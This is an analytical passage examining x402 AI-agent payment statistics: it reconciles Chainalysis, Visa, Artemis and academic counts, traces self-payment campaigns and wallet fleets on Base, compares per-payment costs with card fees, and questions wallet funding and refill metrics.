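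Self-payments could explain most of the difference. Ling and colleagues found 27.5 million payments from a wallet to itself, and excluding them lowers the estimate to about 140 million, less than 2% above Chainalysis's total. If Chainalysis left these out, that would also help explain why it announced the 100 million mark only in June. Base passed that mark before the end of 2025 under Ling and colleagues' rule, but without self-payments it had reached only about 84 million by then and 109 million by 23 June.

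The match doesn't prove that Chainalysis removed self-payments. Leaving PayAI off the list would lower the total by a similar amount, and the firm may have announced the June milestone late. But until Chainalysis explains its counting rule, nobody can safely apply Ling and colleagues' percentages to the 138.5 million. If a fifth of the payments they studied were self-payments, the share in Chainalysis's total could be the same or close to zero.

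### The "72 million in 30 days"

In June 2026, Particle News' *Coinbase’s x402 tops 100 million transactions on Base* reported a much higher figure from the x402 website, 72.41 million transactions worth $24.24 million in the most recent 30 days. If that was correct, x402 was handling more than two million payments a day.

The website's figure was almost certainly out of date. Ling and colleagues found 25.3 million payments on Base from the start of January to 23 June, barely a third of what the website showed for 30 days. Solana can't plausibly account for the rest, because nearly all the payments they found there over 280 days would have had to fall within those 30 days.

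A separate weekly count supports this. Cryptopolitan reported that x402 had 8.7 million transfers in the week of 17 August, its highest weekly total of 2026. Even five weeks at that level would total only 43.5 million. The $24.24 million figure doesn't match summer activity either, since it is about 38 times what Jin and colleagues found on Base over their 30-day period.

The website's numbers fit late 2025 much better. Ling and colleagues counted 64.3 million payments on Base in November and 43.0 million in December, so a 30-day period spanning the two months could have reached 72 million. The website had probably stopped updating the figure but still described it as the latest month's.

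## How the total grew from 2025 to 2026

Chainalysis's count of 138.5 million is cumulative, so it can keep rising even as activity slows. If the weather service sells 100 rain readings in May, ten in June and one in July, its running total rises from 100 to 110 to 111 while its monthly sales fall. Payments per month show whether activity is speeding up or slowing down.

The fullest monthly series for Base comes from the measurement study by Ling and colleagues:

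| Period | Payments | Payers | Payments per payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | About 4.0 million | 175,234 | 23 |
| November 2025 | 64,264,274 | 118,764 | 541 |
| December 2025 | 43,037,136 | 46,791 | 920 |
| January 2026 | About 12.1 million | 14,581 | 832 |
| 1 February to 23 June 2026 | About 13.2 million | – | – |

The October and January totals are estimates, calculated by multiplying the number of payers by the average number of payments per payer. The last row is the rest of the study's 2026 total.

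Of the 136.7 million payments in the study, 107.3 million (78%) were made in November and December 2025. The running total had passed 111 million by January 1, 2026, and grew by 25.3 million over the next 174 days.

At the end of October, Dune (2025) reported 3.6 million x402 transactions on Ethereum-type blockchains, most of them on Base. This count supports the estimate for that month.

### PING, self-payments and the December surge

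To find out what made daily payments rise or fall, Ling and colleagues looked for sudden jumps. At each candidate date, they fitted one trend line to the three weeks before and another to the three weeks after, then measured the gap between the lines. They did the same at 159 ordinary dates to see how large a gap could arise by chance. They then compared the dates of the biggest jumps with the activity of particular wallets and with news about x402.

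The first big jump came on 25 October 2025 with the launch of PING, the speculative token that buyers could mint (create) only by paying through x402. The jump is estimated at about 1.46 million payments a day. That is too high for late October alone, since the whole month had only about 4 million payments, but the estimate also includes the first half of November, when daily payments were much higher.

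PING attracted many people, and October had more payers than any other month in the study. But these people were buying a token, so their payments are weak evidence of demand for weather data or computing power.

The sharpest jump in the series came on 13 November, when three wallets began paying themselves. Together they made 27.1 million of these payments in about two weeks, or roughly 20 a second. All three stopped within two seconds of each other on 28 November, which strongly suggests that one operator ran them. Their first funds came from the exchanges Binance and Gate, so the public ledger doesn't show who the operator was.

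These payments made up 42% of November's total. They also help explain the record week reported in Cryptopolitan's *AI agents have started paying each other more often* (2026), when x402 handled 20.1 million transfers, 18.7 million of them on Base. At their average pace, the three wallets would have made about 12.6 million payments in a week, or around two-thirds of that week's Base transfers if it fell during their campaign.

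Even without PING and the self-payments, November had about 37 million payments, nine times as many as October, so they don't explain the whole increase.

The next surge began on 8 December and added about 650,000 payments a day. Ling and colleagues trace it to two operations, lnpay and t54, in which many wallets paid into a central address. Version 2 of x402 came out three days later and had no visible effect on the number of payments.

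### The fall in January

On 1 January 2026, Coinbase, the largest facilitator, began charging for each payment it settled. The daily count dropped by about 684,000 that day, the largest sustained fall in the series.

The timing suggests that much of the traffic depended on the free service. When a facilitator covers the gas and charges nothing, an operator can send millions of payments between its own wallets at almost no cost. Even a small fee makes that expensive, though a customer who needs a rain reading may barely notice the fee.

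However, the largest groups of wallets were also winding down that month, and Ling and colleagues don't separate this from the effect of the fee. January still averaged about 390,000 payments a day, against some 92,000 a day from February to 23 June. Much of the decline therefore came after the fee had started. Some operators may have taken a few weeks to react, or they may have planned to stop anyway. A comparison with facilitators whose prices stayed the same would help to show how much of the decline the fee caused.

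Other trackers also show a fall, but from a much lower peak. The blockchain project GOAT Network (2026) reported a peak of about 731,000 transactions a day in December and a drop of more than 90%, to roughly 57,000, by February. Ling and colleagues' December average was almost 1.4 million a day. GOAT Network attributed the December peak partly to PING, but PING had launched in October and the December jump came from lnpay and t54.

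The monthly count from Artemis, the analytics firm that supplied Visa's data, is flatter still. It peaked at 4.85 million in December and was 2.89 million in May, according to CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* (2026). The December figure is about a ninth of Ling and colleagues' count for Base alone, so Artemis has probably filtered out most of the large campaigns. Its filter must be stricter than the one behind Visa's adjusted total of 109.6 million, because even twelve months at the December peak would total only 58 million.

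If Artemis's filter is sound, the boom and the crash were both much smaller among ordinary users, though the filtered count still fell by about 40% between December and May.

### Fewer payers, more payments each

Payments on Base rose almost elevenfold between October and December 2025 because the average wallet paid more often. It went from 23 payments a month to 920, while the number of paying wallets fell by 73%.

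By January the number of payers had fallen 92% from October, to 14,581. Ling and colleagues conclude that the growth was "intensive", with fewer wallets each doing more. They argue that a spreading technology should attract more users.

That is a fair objection to treating the late-2025 boom as wide adoption, with two caveats. First, each wallet counts as a separate payer. Someone who minted PING from ten wallets counts as ten payers, so the October figure may overstate how many people were paying, and therefore how many later stopped. Second, payments per payer can rise for ordinary reasons, such as a developer trying an agent in October and putting it into regular use in December.

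The December average, though, is a poor measure of a typical developer because a small set of wallets made most of the payments, even after the biggest campaigns had ended. Ling and colleagues measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where every payer makes the same number of payments, to 1, where one payer makes them all. It was 0.99 in the last quarter of 2025, 0.93 in the first quarter of 2026 and 0.97 in the second.

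Later data show the same pattern. ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, a tracker that covers x402 and other agent payment systems, attributes 87% of the agent payments it has recorded to 446 addresses. Of the 39,843 paying addresses, about half had paid only once. A real market with a few busy companies and many people trying it out could look similar, so concentration alone doesn't show that the payments are artificial.

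### Chainalysis on the first 100 million

Chainalysis took a more favourable view in June 2026, when it announced that x402 had passed 100 million transactions on Base. It acknowledged that speculation, especially in PING, had driven much of the first surge, and that growth had slowed in early 2026. But it argued that use had outlasted the PING speculation and that people were making agent payments part of their regular work.

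Crowdfund Insider cites two results from that analysis in support. Some wallets make their first payment to themselves to check that everything works, and the share of these testers that went on to pay someone else rose fourfold in six months. Weekly retention, which normally means the share of wallets active in one week that are active again in the next, swung widely during the PING craze but rose overall.

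The first result is encouraging but limited. It counts wallets, so the three that paid themselves 27 million times would barely affect it. The coverage doesn't give the starting rate, though, so a fourfold rise could mean an increase from 1% to 4% or from 20% to 80%. The share could also have risen because fewer people were running tests. And a payment to a different wallet may still go to the same owner.

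PING attracted many people who paid for a short time and left, which may also explain the rise in retention. Once they had gone, the remaining wallets would show better retention even if none of them had changed their behaviour.

Many of the most persistent wallets were also the least likely to be ordinary customers. Among payers that lasted more than a week, Ling and colleagues compared how many were still active after four weeks:

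- 94% of those that paid themselves or belonged to a fully closed group of wallets
- 80% of those in other groups linked by shared funding or similar traces
- 59% of those that paid services advertised in Coinbase's catalogue and had no known link to an operator

A script can run for months without serving a customer, and real users may try a service and then stop using it. Retention would therefore be more informative if Chainalysis reported it separately for wallets that paid unrelated sellers.

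But Chainalysis was right that some activity continued after PING. GOAT Network reported 3.1 million transactions on Base in the 30 days to late May 2026, even though that was a fairly quiet part of the year.

### The rebound from June

Daily payments jumped again on 9 June 2026, by about 395,000. Ling and colleagues found that one wallet paying one other wallet was responsible.

Crypto News Navigator's *Agentic payments surge to the highest level in 3 months*, which probably describes this rebound, suggested at the time that it could be an early phase of wider growth. It also reported that the average x402 payment had fallen to a three-month low of about 11 cents. A single wallet sending huge numbers of tiny payments would produce both the higher count and the lower average.

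*State of Agentic Commerce* (2026), by Merit Systems, the company behind the tracker x402scan, counted 13.5 million x402 payments in the 30 days to 1 July, including payments outside Base. Merit attributed the payments to agents and thought growth was accelerating because the last seven days were busier than the monthly average. But the June pair started about a week into those 30 days, which would make the final week busier than average even if everyone else's activity stayed the same. If the pair kept up its initial pace, it made about 8.7 million of the 13.5 million payments.

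In July, Forkast (2026) reported 75.41 million transactions in the previous 30 days, more than five times Merit's count. Forkast's dollar value matched the outdated figure on the x402 website, so both of its numbers probably came from there.

Activity stayed well above its spring level in July and August. Jin and colleagues counted 11.6 million payments on Base in the 30 days to 3 August, and Bitquery counted 9.7 million in August under its wider rule. Most of the August payments were between another pair of wallets. Bitquery found that one had paid the other about three times a second since mid-July, for a total of 13.2 million payments in 52 days. These payments started more than a month after those between the June pair, so the two pairs are probably different, though one operator could be behind both.

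At a steady pace, this wallet would have made 7 to 8 million of August's payments. That would leave about 2 to 3 million for everyone else on Base, similar to the total for May.

Cryptopolitan reported 4.2 million transfers on Base in the week of 17 August, nearly twice the average of 2.2 million a week from Bitquery's total for the month. That week could have been well above average, but a gap this large suggests that the two sources also counted differently. Even on Cryptopolitan's figure, Base had less than a quarter of the traffic that week that it had in its record week in November 2025.

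x402 as a whole recovered more than Base did. Solana's share of weekly transfers rose from about 6% in that record week to 38% in August, according to Cryptopolitan. Base's figures alone therefore understate the protocol's growth in 2026.

### Testing the exponential forecast

Monthly payments on Base rose sixteenfold from October to November 2025, then fell by a third in December and by 72% in January. They declined further in the spring before rebounding in the summer. This pattern differs from the steady multiplication that Jardine's forecast implies.

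The apparent trend depends on the starting month. Jin and colleagues' 30-day total is about four times the average pace from February to 23 June, which could look like the start of exponential growth, but it is also 82% below November's total.

In Ling and colleagues' data, more than four-fifths of payments came before 2026. Exponential growth would instead put most of the total in the latest months. If payments doubled every quarter, the latest quarter would contain about half of all payments ever made.

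Chainalysis's own totals don't show exponential growth either. Crowdfund Insider reports that the first 100 million payments took roughly three quarters, starting from near zero in mid-2025, which would put the milestone around the end of March 2026. In that case, Base averaged about 11 million payments a month before the milestone and at most 6.4 million a month over the next six months. If the 100 million instead includes payments up to the June announcement, the averages were about 9 million before and 10 million after, which is fairly steady growth but still not exponential.

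The large pairs make the recent trend look stronger than it was. Assuming the June pair kept its initial pace, Base averaged roughly 1.5 million payments every 30 days without it from February to 23 June. The remaining 2 to 3 million in August is somewhat higher, but the estimates are too rough, and the counting rules too different, to tell whether other users were making more payments.

Growth could still speed up later. Jardine's argument is about network effects, so evidence for it should appear in the number of independent buyers and sellers before it appears in the payment count. Hodge found that the number of apparent agents using x402 rose in the spring, peaked around the middle of 2026 and then fell.

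No monthly payment count for Base covers September, October or November. x402intel's *What is the latest verifiable floor for x402 settlement activity?* (2026), from a small independent tracker, found 5,620 buyers on Base in the 30 days to 12 October. This is a minimum because it includes only payments that x402intel could match to a seller in a catalogue. On 20 November, x402intel's *New on-chain record* (2026) announced a new high of 16,000 distinct buyers, up from 13,000. The October and November figures may differ in scope, so comparing them isn't a reliable way to measure growth. But the rise from 13,000 to 16,000 is in the direction Jardine predicted.

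## Payment sizes and the cost of each payment

In Chainalysis's October report, more than 87% of x402 payments were for less than 10 cents, and the smallest were for about a hundredth of a cent. Payments of 1 to 10 cents were the most common, according to FintecDaily. Keyrock found a median payment between 1 and 10 cents, according to the blockchain security company OpenZeppelin (2026).

However, Keyrock put only 76% of payments below 30 cents. Every payment under 10 cents is also under 30 cents, so the two firms must have counted different payments.

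### Most of the payments, little of the money

Payments above a dollar made up 95% of the total value, according to Chainalysis's June analysis. Payments between 10 cents and a dollar made up another 4%, according to Crowdfund Insider, which leaves about 1% for payments below 10 cents.

Suppose the weather service makes 1,000 sales:

| Item | Price | Sales | Income | Share of sales | Share of income |
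|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain reading | 2 cents | 880 | $17.60 | 88% | 1.4% |
| Detailed forecast | 50 cents | 80 | $40.00 | 8% | 3.2% |
| Ten years of rain records | $30 | 40 | $1,200.00 | 4% | 95.4% |

Both of Chainalysis's results hold here. If the rain gauge broke, the service would lose 88% of its sales but very little of its income.

Real payments on Base can be just as lopsided. The lnpay operation, which helped cause the December surge, received 31.6 million payments, or 23% of all those that Ling and colleagues counted, but these totaled only $415,765, less than 1% of the money. Ling and colleagues also found 57,356 signed USDC transfers of more than $1,000 on Base, most of them unrelated to x402. These made up 0.04% of all signed transfers but 89% of their dollar value.

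The Arbitrum contract that accounted for most of the $2.6 billion headline figure is a similar case. Bitquery found that the contract's median payment in August was $749 and that one payment was for $10 million.

### The 49% from "early 2025"

Crowdfund Insider, FintecDaily and TFTC's *95% of Agentic Payment Value Now Flows Above $1, Chainalysis Data Shows* (2026) all date the earlier share, 49%, to early 2025. That date can't be right, because Coinbase didn't launch x402 until May 2025, according to the same TFTC article.

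"Early 2025" may be a loose way of describing the protocol's first few months. In that case the 49% comes from very little data, since Chainalysis counted only about 1,500 payments by the middle of the year. If those payments averaged 32 cents, they totaled about $480, and a single $100 purchase would have made up about a fifth of that. The 49% could also come from later in 2025, when there were far more payments, and the increase would then mean much more.

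TFTC concluded that agents had moved beyond "toy-money", and FintecDaily similarly suggested that they were now paying for larger things, such as computing time by the hour and bulk data. That is possible, but the share of larger payments can rise even while spending on them falls. Artemis's filtered data show monthly x402 volume falling from $5.15 million in November 2025 to $1.19 million in May 2026, according to CryptoSlate. If Chainalysis's shares applied to those two months, the total value of payments above a dollar would have fallen from about $2.5 million to $1.1 million while their share almost doubled.

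### Why the average is a poor guide

In Ling and colleagues' data, few payments are close to the mean of 32 cents. The weather service's mean payment is $1.26, but nothing it sells costs between 50 cents and $30.

Payments with no outside customer also raise the mean. Ling and colleagues could prove that 21% of the payments went from a wallet to itself or stayed inside a closed group of wallets. These payments averaged 82 cents and made up 54% of the total dollar value. Without them, the mean falls to 19 cents.

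It also depends heavily on the period and the filter:

| Source | Payments covered | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptopolitan | Base, record week in November 2025 | 52 cents |
| Visa | All x402 to 21 April 2026, identified wash and test payments removed | 14 cents |
| CryptoSlate | All x402 in May 2026, filtered by Artemis | 41 cents |
| Ling and colleagues | Base, 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 | 32 cents |
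| Jin and colleagues | Base, 30 days to 3 August 2026 | 5.5 cents |
| Cryptopolitan | Base, week of 17 August 2026 | 4.6 cents |
| Hodge | Three blockchains, published September 2026 | 26 cents |

Each mean in the table is the dollar total divided by the number of payments. Two differ from the figures their sources report. CryptoSlate gives 52 cents for May, which doesn't match its monthly totals. Visa describes the average payment as "a fraction of a cent", but its totals give a mean of 14 cents.

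The fall from 52 cents to less than 5 is too large to result from filtering. Cryptopolitan reports that x402 payments on Base totaled $9.78 million in the record week of November and $191,816 in the week of 17 August. This 98% drop is much steeper than the drop in the number of payments.

With a summer average of 5.5 cents, at most one payment in 18 could have been for a dollar or more, even if all the others were worth nothing.

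The 87%, the 95% and the 32 cents are also hard to reconcile. If payments under 10 cents were 87% of the count but only 1% of the money, a 32-cent mean would require them to average about 0.4 cents. Yet FintecDaily reports that 1 to 10 cents was the most common range. The most likely explanation is that the figures cover different periods. The 95% is for early 2026, while the 87% appears to cover everything up to September.

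### Three cents by card and on Base

Chainalysis argues that blockchains suit such small payments better than cards. FintecDaily gives the example of a three-cent purchase. If a card processor charged the seller 30 cents, the fixed fee in Keyrock's estimate, plus 3% of the price, the seller would pay just over 30 cents in fees and lose about 27 cents on the sale.

On Base the main cost is gas, which the facilitator pays. Ling and colleagues estimated this cost from 39 transactions on one day in June. An average payment used 86,288 units of gas, the network's measure of computing work. They multiplied this by that day's gas price and by the price of ether, the currency Base charges gas in. They estimated a total of $355,583 for all 136.7 million payments, or 0.26 cents each. Allowing for cheaper and busier days gave a range of $96,000 to $554,000, or 0.07 to 0.41 cents each.

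The researchers then repeated the estimate with 612 transactions spread across facilitators and months, and got $142,996, or about 0.10 cents per payment. The second estimate is probably more accurate because gas was cheaper in November and December, when most of the payments took place. Keyrock's figure of a hundredth of a cent looks too low for x402, as even the bottom of Ling and colleagues' range is seven times higher.

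The facilitator may also charge a fee, as Coinbase has done since January 2026. The seller's server sends the payment to the facilitator, so this fee normally falls on the seller. The table uses a deliberately high fee of one cent, about four times the main gas estimate:

| | Card | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays | 3 cents | 3 cents |
| Seller pays in fees | About 30 cents | 1 cent (assumed) |
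| Seller keeps | Loses about 27 cents | 2 cents |
| Facilitator pays in gas | – | 0.10 to 0.26 cents |

Chainalysis is therefore right about a single three-cent purchase. A card would still cost more even if the facilitator's fee were many times the gas cost.

The comparison leaves out the cost of buying USDC for the agent to spend and of converting it back when a seller wants dollars in a bank account. The card fee also pays for protections that x402 lacks, including chargebacks. These protections matter little for a three-cent reading but more for the $30 set of rain records.

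A card is also a realistic option at that price. Under the same assumed tariff, the fee on a $30 payment is $1.20, or 4%, compared with a third of the price on a one-dollar sale. The case against cards is therefore weaker for the larger payments, which account for most of the money, than for the tiny ones that make up most of the count.

Base has its own lower limit on payment size, because recording a payment costs roughly the same whether it moves three dollars or a hundredth of a cent. For a payment of a hundredth of a cent, the gas costs 10 to 26 times the payment itself. Payments this small make sense for the buyer and seller only because the facilitator covers the gas, and that subsidy also makes it cheap to inflate the payment count. Ling and colleagues' main estimate is that $240,943 of the gas went on payments by operators they could identify.

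### Prepaid balances and batching

A seller can spread the 30-cent fee over many purchases by charging the card less often. Suppose the cyclist pays the weather service five dollars by card and the agent draws on that balance. Under the assumed tariff, the deposit costs the service 45 cents in card fees. Five dollars covers 166 three-cent purchases, so the card fee is 0.27 cents per purchase, almost exactly the main estimate for gas on Base.

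Cards can therefore be used for three-cent purchases if the customer makes enough of them from the same seller. The cyclist has to open an account, though, and the money is stuck there if the tour is cancelled. An agent that wants one reading from each of 100 weather services would have to make 100 deposits, totaling $500, to buy $3 worth of readings. With x402, it could pay all of them from the same wallet.

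Few wallets seem to use this advantage. In Ling and colleagues' data, 95% of payers on Solana sent at least nine-tenths of their payments to a single recipient, and on Base, a typical pair of the 40 busiest recipients had no customers in common. A prepaid balance could have handled many of these payments. But many of these wallets belonged to large operators or paid only once, so the pattern is weak evidence of what an ordinary agent would do with access to more sellers.

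x402's batch scheme applies the same idea on the blockchain. If collecting on the buyer's vouchers costs as much gas as an ordinary payment, spreading it over 100 purchases brings the cost down from 0.26 cents to less than 0.003 cents each, plus a share of the cost of the initial deposit. That would make even a payment of a hundredth of a cent worth processing. The buyer again has to set money aside for one seller, so batching suits an agent that checks the rain every ten minutes better than one planning a single tour.

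### The Machine Payments Protocol

The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) is a newer system for the same kind of purchase. Stripe, a payments company, and Tempo, a blockchain built for payments, launched it in mid-March 2026, with contributions from Visa. The buyer and seller deal directly, without the separate facilitator that x402 usually has.

Dune's *Agentic payments*, the documentation for a dataset on both protocols, describes two ways to pay through MPP. A charge settles one purchase immediately. A session takes a deposit first and settles several purchases together later, much as x402's batch scheme does. MPP's design has included batching from early on, whereas x402 began with one transaction for each purchase.

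MPP had settled about $25,000 over roughly 115,000 transactions by 21 April 2026, according to Visa. In those first five weeks or so, it handled fewer transactions than x402 did on Base on an average day in the first half of 2026. These early figures are a poor guide to MPP's size now. The transaction count may also understate how much agents bought, because a single session can cover many purchases.

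The average MPP transaction was about 22 cents, compared with 14 cents for x402 in the same data. A fixed card fee would exceed either amount.

MPP supports more than one form of payment. Visa has written a specification for card payments, and Smith (2026), in *Ripple Bets on Stripe and Tempo's Payment Standard to Get AI Agents*, reports that the crypto company Ripple has added support for its token XRP and its stablecoin RLUSD. Using a card through MPP doesn't by itself remove the card's fixed fee, so a three-cent card payment would presumably still lose money unless the seller combined it with others.

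Visa and Artemis expect agents to use cards for larger purchases and stablecoins for very small ones, according to The Block's *Visa says stablecoins will power micro-commerce in AI agentic economy* (2026). That forecast suits Visa, which earns its money from cards, but it is also consistent with the cost of each kind of payment. AgentCard, which the blockchain software company Alchemy launched in June 2026, already uses both, paying by card by default and switching to a stablecoin where the seller accepts one, OpenZeppelin reports.

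TFTC, which prefers that agents pay in bitcoin, proposes a test of the claim that ordinary payment systems can't do this job. The claim would look much weaker if MPP or something like it came to handle most agent payments without settling them on a blockchain. Blockchain data alone couldn't show whether this had happened. Dune's dataset includes MPP payments only when they settle on Tempo, so it would miss card payments that agents made through the protocol.

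## How agents' wallets are funded and how soon they spend

Chainalysis used the timing of deposits into AI agents' wallets as evidence that automated purchases were becoming routine. Its October report measured how soon a wallet made a payment after its first deposit and how often it received another deposit.

### From the first deposit to the refill

A developer can set up a wallet without help by generating a key, sending USDC to the new address and writing code that signs payments. Keeping the agent from overspending is harder. *Technical deep dive* (2026), published by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, warns that connecting the wallet, payment protocols and monitoring can take months, and that developers have to build their own budget controls. AWS sells an alternative, Bedrock AgentCore payments, so it has an interest in making the job sound difficult. The service appeared as a preview in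 spring 2026 and became generally available on 18 August, according to AWS's *AgentCore payments is now generally available in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026).

Suppose the developer of the tour-planning agent uses AgentCore. The money then goes through six steps:

1. The developer connects the agent to a wallet provider, either Coinbase or Stripe's Privy. The provider hosts a wallet that belongs to the cyclist.
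2. The cyclist deposits five dollars, in a stablecoin or with a debit card.
3. The cyclist gives the agent permission to use the wallet.
4. The developer's software opens a payment session for this one task, with a maximum spend and an expiry time, such as 50 cents and one hour.
5. When the weather service asks for two cents, AgentCore checks the request against the session's limits. If the payment fits, the wallet provider signs it. If not, AgentCore rejects it.
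6. When the five dollars run low, the cyclist makes another deposit.

AWS's *Agents that transact* covers the deposit and the permission. AWS's *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* defines the session and explains that the money belongs to the end user, not the developer, although a developer who runs an agent for their own work is also the end user.

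The AI model never handles the developer's credentials. AgentCore keeps them in a separate store and uses short-lived tokens to instruct the wallet provider, according to The Paypers' *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available*. AWS enforces spending limits in its own infrastructure, outside the model. A budget written into the agent's instructions works only if the model follows it, and a misleading web page might cause the model to exceed it.

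AgentCore now supports price ceilings under x402's upto scheme, which complicates checking purchases against a budget. A safe budget has to set aside the full amount the agent authorises until the seller makes the final charge. Otherwise, several open purchases could together exceed the limit.

### What a spending limit prevents

A session limit is most useful when the software malfunctions. If a bug made the agent buy the same rain reading repeatedly, AgentCore would stop it after 25 purchases under a 50-cent limit. Without the limit, the agent could make 250 purchases and empty the five-dollar wallet. The expiry time also prevents an agent that freezes today from resuming its purchases next week.

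But the limit applies to each session, so total spending also depends on how many sessions the developer's software opens. Ten 50-cent sessions can use up the whole five dollars. If the bug also opens new sessions, the wallet's balance may be the last protection, which is a good reason to keep deposits small.

A spending limit alone doesn't prevent bad purchases. The agent could spend its 50 cents on a fake weather service, or on a real one that never delivers, and stay within the limit. The limit protects the wallet's owner from the agent, but it doesn't stop a company from paying itself to inflate the payment count, because the company can set the limit high.

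The public record on Base contains only the deposits and the payments, not the session, its budget or any rejected purchases. Chainalysis's wallet measures depend on the time between deposits and payments.

### From 73 days to 18 minutes

The median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Grigera Naón also reports that about two-thirds of new wallets now spend within an hour of receiving funds.

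If both figures cover the same wallets, the half that paid within 18 minutes is also counted in the two-thirds that paid within an hour. Another sixth paid in the next 42 minutes. The remaining third took longer than an hour, but neither figure shows how much longer.

Grigera Naón doesn't give the number of wallets behind these figures or explain how Chainalysis assigned wallets to each period. The method matters because it could lower the later group's median even if owners were no faster than before. If Chainalysis grouped wallets by the date of the first deposit and included only those that had since paid, a wallet funded in October 2025 had almost a year to make its first payment, while one funded in September 2026 had at most a month before the quarter ended. Most of the slow wallets would then be missing from the later group.

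Grouping by the date of the first payment avoids that problem but creates another, because some people pay from wallets they already had. Suppose nine people start using x402 in late 2025 and another nine in the third quarter of 2026. All 18 add USDC to a wallet, and their agents buy a rain reading 18 minutes later. Some create a new wallet for the agent, while others use one they first funded about 73 days earlier to trade tokens. For the older wallets, the measured delay starts at that earlier, unrelated deposit.

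| | New wallets (18 minutes) | Old wallets (73 days) | Median | Spend within an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 | 5 | 73 days | 44% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 6 | 3 | 18 minutes | 67% |

The median falls by a factor of more than 5,800, although everyone behaves the same way and the number of new wallets rises only from four to six. The share of wallets that spend within an hour shows the size of the change much better. Grigera Naón gives that share only for the recent period, so the increase could be large or small.

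No one has published a count of old and new wallets, so this explanation is an inference, but the dates support it. If Chainalysis grouped wallets by payment date, at least half of the late-2025 wallets had waited at least 73 days before their first payment. The PING token launched on 25 October 2025. For someone who first paid that day, 73 days earlier was 13 August, when x402 had hardly any users. Even for someone who first paid on 31 December, it was 19 October, still before PING. It's unlikely that most of these wallets' owners had put money aside in August or September for an AI agent to spend through x402. They more likely had crypto already and used it when PING launched.

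The x402 wallets in Chainalysis's June analysis were 197 days old on average, compared with 423 days for Base users generally, according to Crowdfund Insider, which saw this as a sign that the protocol might be attracting newcomers. If Chainalysis measured the ages in June, the wallets' average creation date was around the end of November 2025. The average could hide a mixture of very old and very new wallets, but x402 clearly wasn't relying only on long-standing crypto users.

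A move towards new wallets would itself be good news for x402, because someone who creates a wallet for an agent has deliberately chosen to use one, or at least to try. But the median would then have fallen because of a change in who was paying and from which wallet, and owners might be no quicker to start using an agent.

Better tools could have a similar effect. A service that creates the wallet during set-up encourages users to deposit a few dollars and test a purchase straight away, so 18 minutes may be roughly how long the instructions take to follow. AWS launched its preview between the two periods, but nobody has reported how many of the wallets came from it.

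Other tools could push the median wait back up. *Agentic Payments*, a guide from the blockchain data company Glassnode, describes two ways for an agent to buy Glassnode's data. One uses the customer's existing Coinbase balance, without a separate wallet or new deposit, and the other uses USDC the customer already holds. The accompanying video goes from set-up to paid data in about a minute. But if a customer first put USDC in a wallet two years ago, and Chainalysis included that wallet, it would count as a two-year wait.

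### The 90% refill rate

Chainalysis also measured the share of "qualifying active wallets" that received another deposit within 30 days. It rose to about 90% from roughly 71% a year earlier, which Grigera Naón takes as a sign of continuing work.

Press coverage of the report doesn't define "qualifying" or give the number of wallets that qualified. Chainalysis may have included only wallets it could follow for a full 30 days, which would be a sensible precaution. Or it may have required a wallet to make a certain number of payments or be active on more than one day.

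The second kind of rule would greatly change what the 90% means. Ling and colleagues found that 72.64% of paying wallets on Base were active on only one day. Out of 1,000 such paying wallets, the rule would exclude about 726 and keep 274. If 90% of those 274 received another deposit and none of the excluded wallets did, the total would be about 247, or a quarter of the original 1,000. Because the rule removes most one-off experiments before the calculation, the result can't show how common they are.

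The earlier figure may also rest on very few wallets, because x402 was still tiny in the third quarter of 2025. If 100 wallets qualified then, 71 of them received another deposit. Reaching 90% would have taken 19 more, and one company could have owned all 19.

How often a wallet needs a refill also depends on how much its owner puts in. Consider two agents that each buy ten rain readings a day, at a daily cost of 20 cents:

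| | Cautious owner | Less cautious owner |
|---|---|---|
| First deposit | $5 | $10 |
| Time until the money runs out | 25 days | 50 days |
| Needs a refill within 30 days | Yes | No |

A refill rate can rise because owners have become more careful, even if their agents do no more work. The usual advice to give an agent a small allowance encourages this caution. Nobody has published typical deposit sizes for the two periods, so the effect could have been large or negligible.

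The average payment has fallen steeply since November 2025, so each deposit lasts longer, which should reduce the need for refills. The refill rate rose anyway, which gives Chainalysis's interpretation some support. That support is limited because a handful of very busy wallets strongly influence the average payment but count as only a few wallets in the refill rate.

The press coverage also leaves unclear what Chainalysis counts as a deposit. If any incoming USDC counts, a trader who sells a token "refills" the wallet without intending to give an agent more money. Payments from a wallet to itself would also count, as would payments within the lnpay fleet, whose wallets received most of their x402 income from one another. Chainalysis may have excluded all of these.

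Even with these gaps, the refill rate is better evidence of regular use than the time to first payment. An owner who adds money a second time has usually seen what happened to the first deposit. The time to first payment reflects only one purchase, which may be the only one the wallet makes.

### A company that pays itself

A company can generate regular wallet use without any customers. Suppose 100 independent customers have qualifying wallets, and 71 of them add money within 30 days. A company then creates 190 wallets, puts five dollars in each and has them buy rain readings from an address it also owns. Each wallet makes its first payment within a minute. Every week, the company sends the money back to the wallets so they can buy more readings.

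| | Customers only | With the company's wallets |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifying wallets | 100 | 290 |
| Wallets that receive another deposit within 30 days | 71 | 261 |
| Refill rate | 71% | 90% |

The median time to first payment also falls below a minute because the company owns most of the wallets, though no customer has changed their behavior.

Ling and colleagues documented this kind of behaviour in a group of wallets called ainalyst, where a central wallet sent money to a paying wallet and got it back 16 seconds later.

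However, a company needs far more wallets to distort these measures than to distort the payment count. In the example, it needs almost two wallets for every customer.

In Ling and colleagues' data, about 34,000 of the 491,587 paying wallets on Base, or 7%, appear only in payments to themselves or within a linked group. If "qualifying" means active on more than one day, nearly all of these known fleet wallets would qualify and most other wallets would not, so the fleets' share would rise to roughly 25%.

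If all the fleet wallets then received another deposit, the other wallets would need a refill rate of about 87% to bring the overall rate to 90%. Fleets of that size would add only about three percentage points, much less than the 19-point rise that Chainalysis reported. To explain the rise, fleets would have to make up a much larger share of qualifying wallets than the known fleets did, and a larger share in 2026 than a year earlier.

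Fleets could have grown in a way that caused the improvement. Ling and colleagues' data end before the quarter that Chainalysis highlights, and they could not identify every fleet. But nobody has shown that such growth happened, so this explanation is speculation. The measured evidence shows only that a fleet can score well on both measures.

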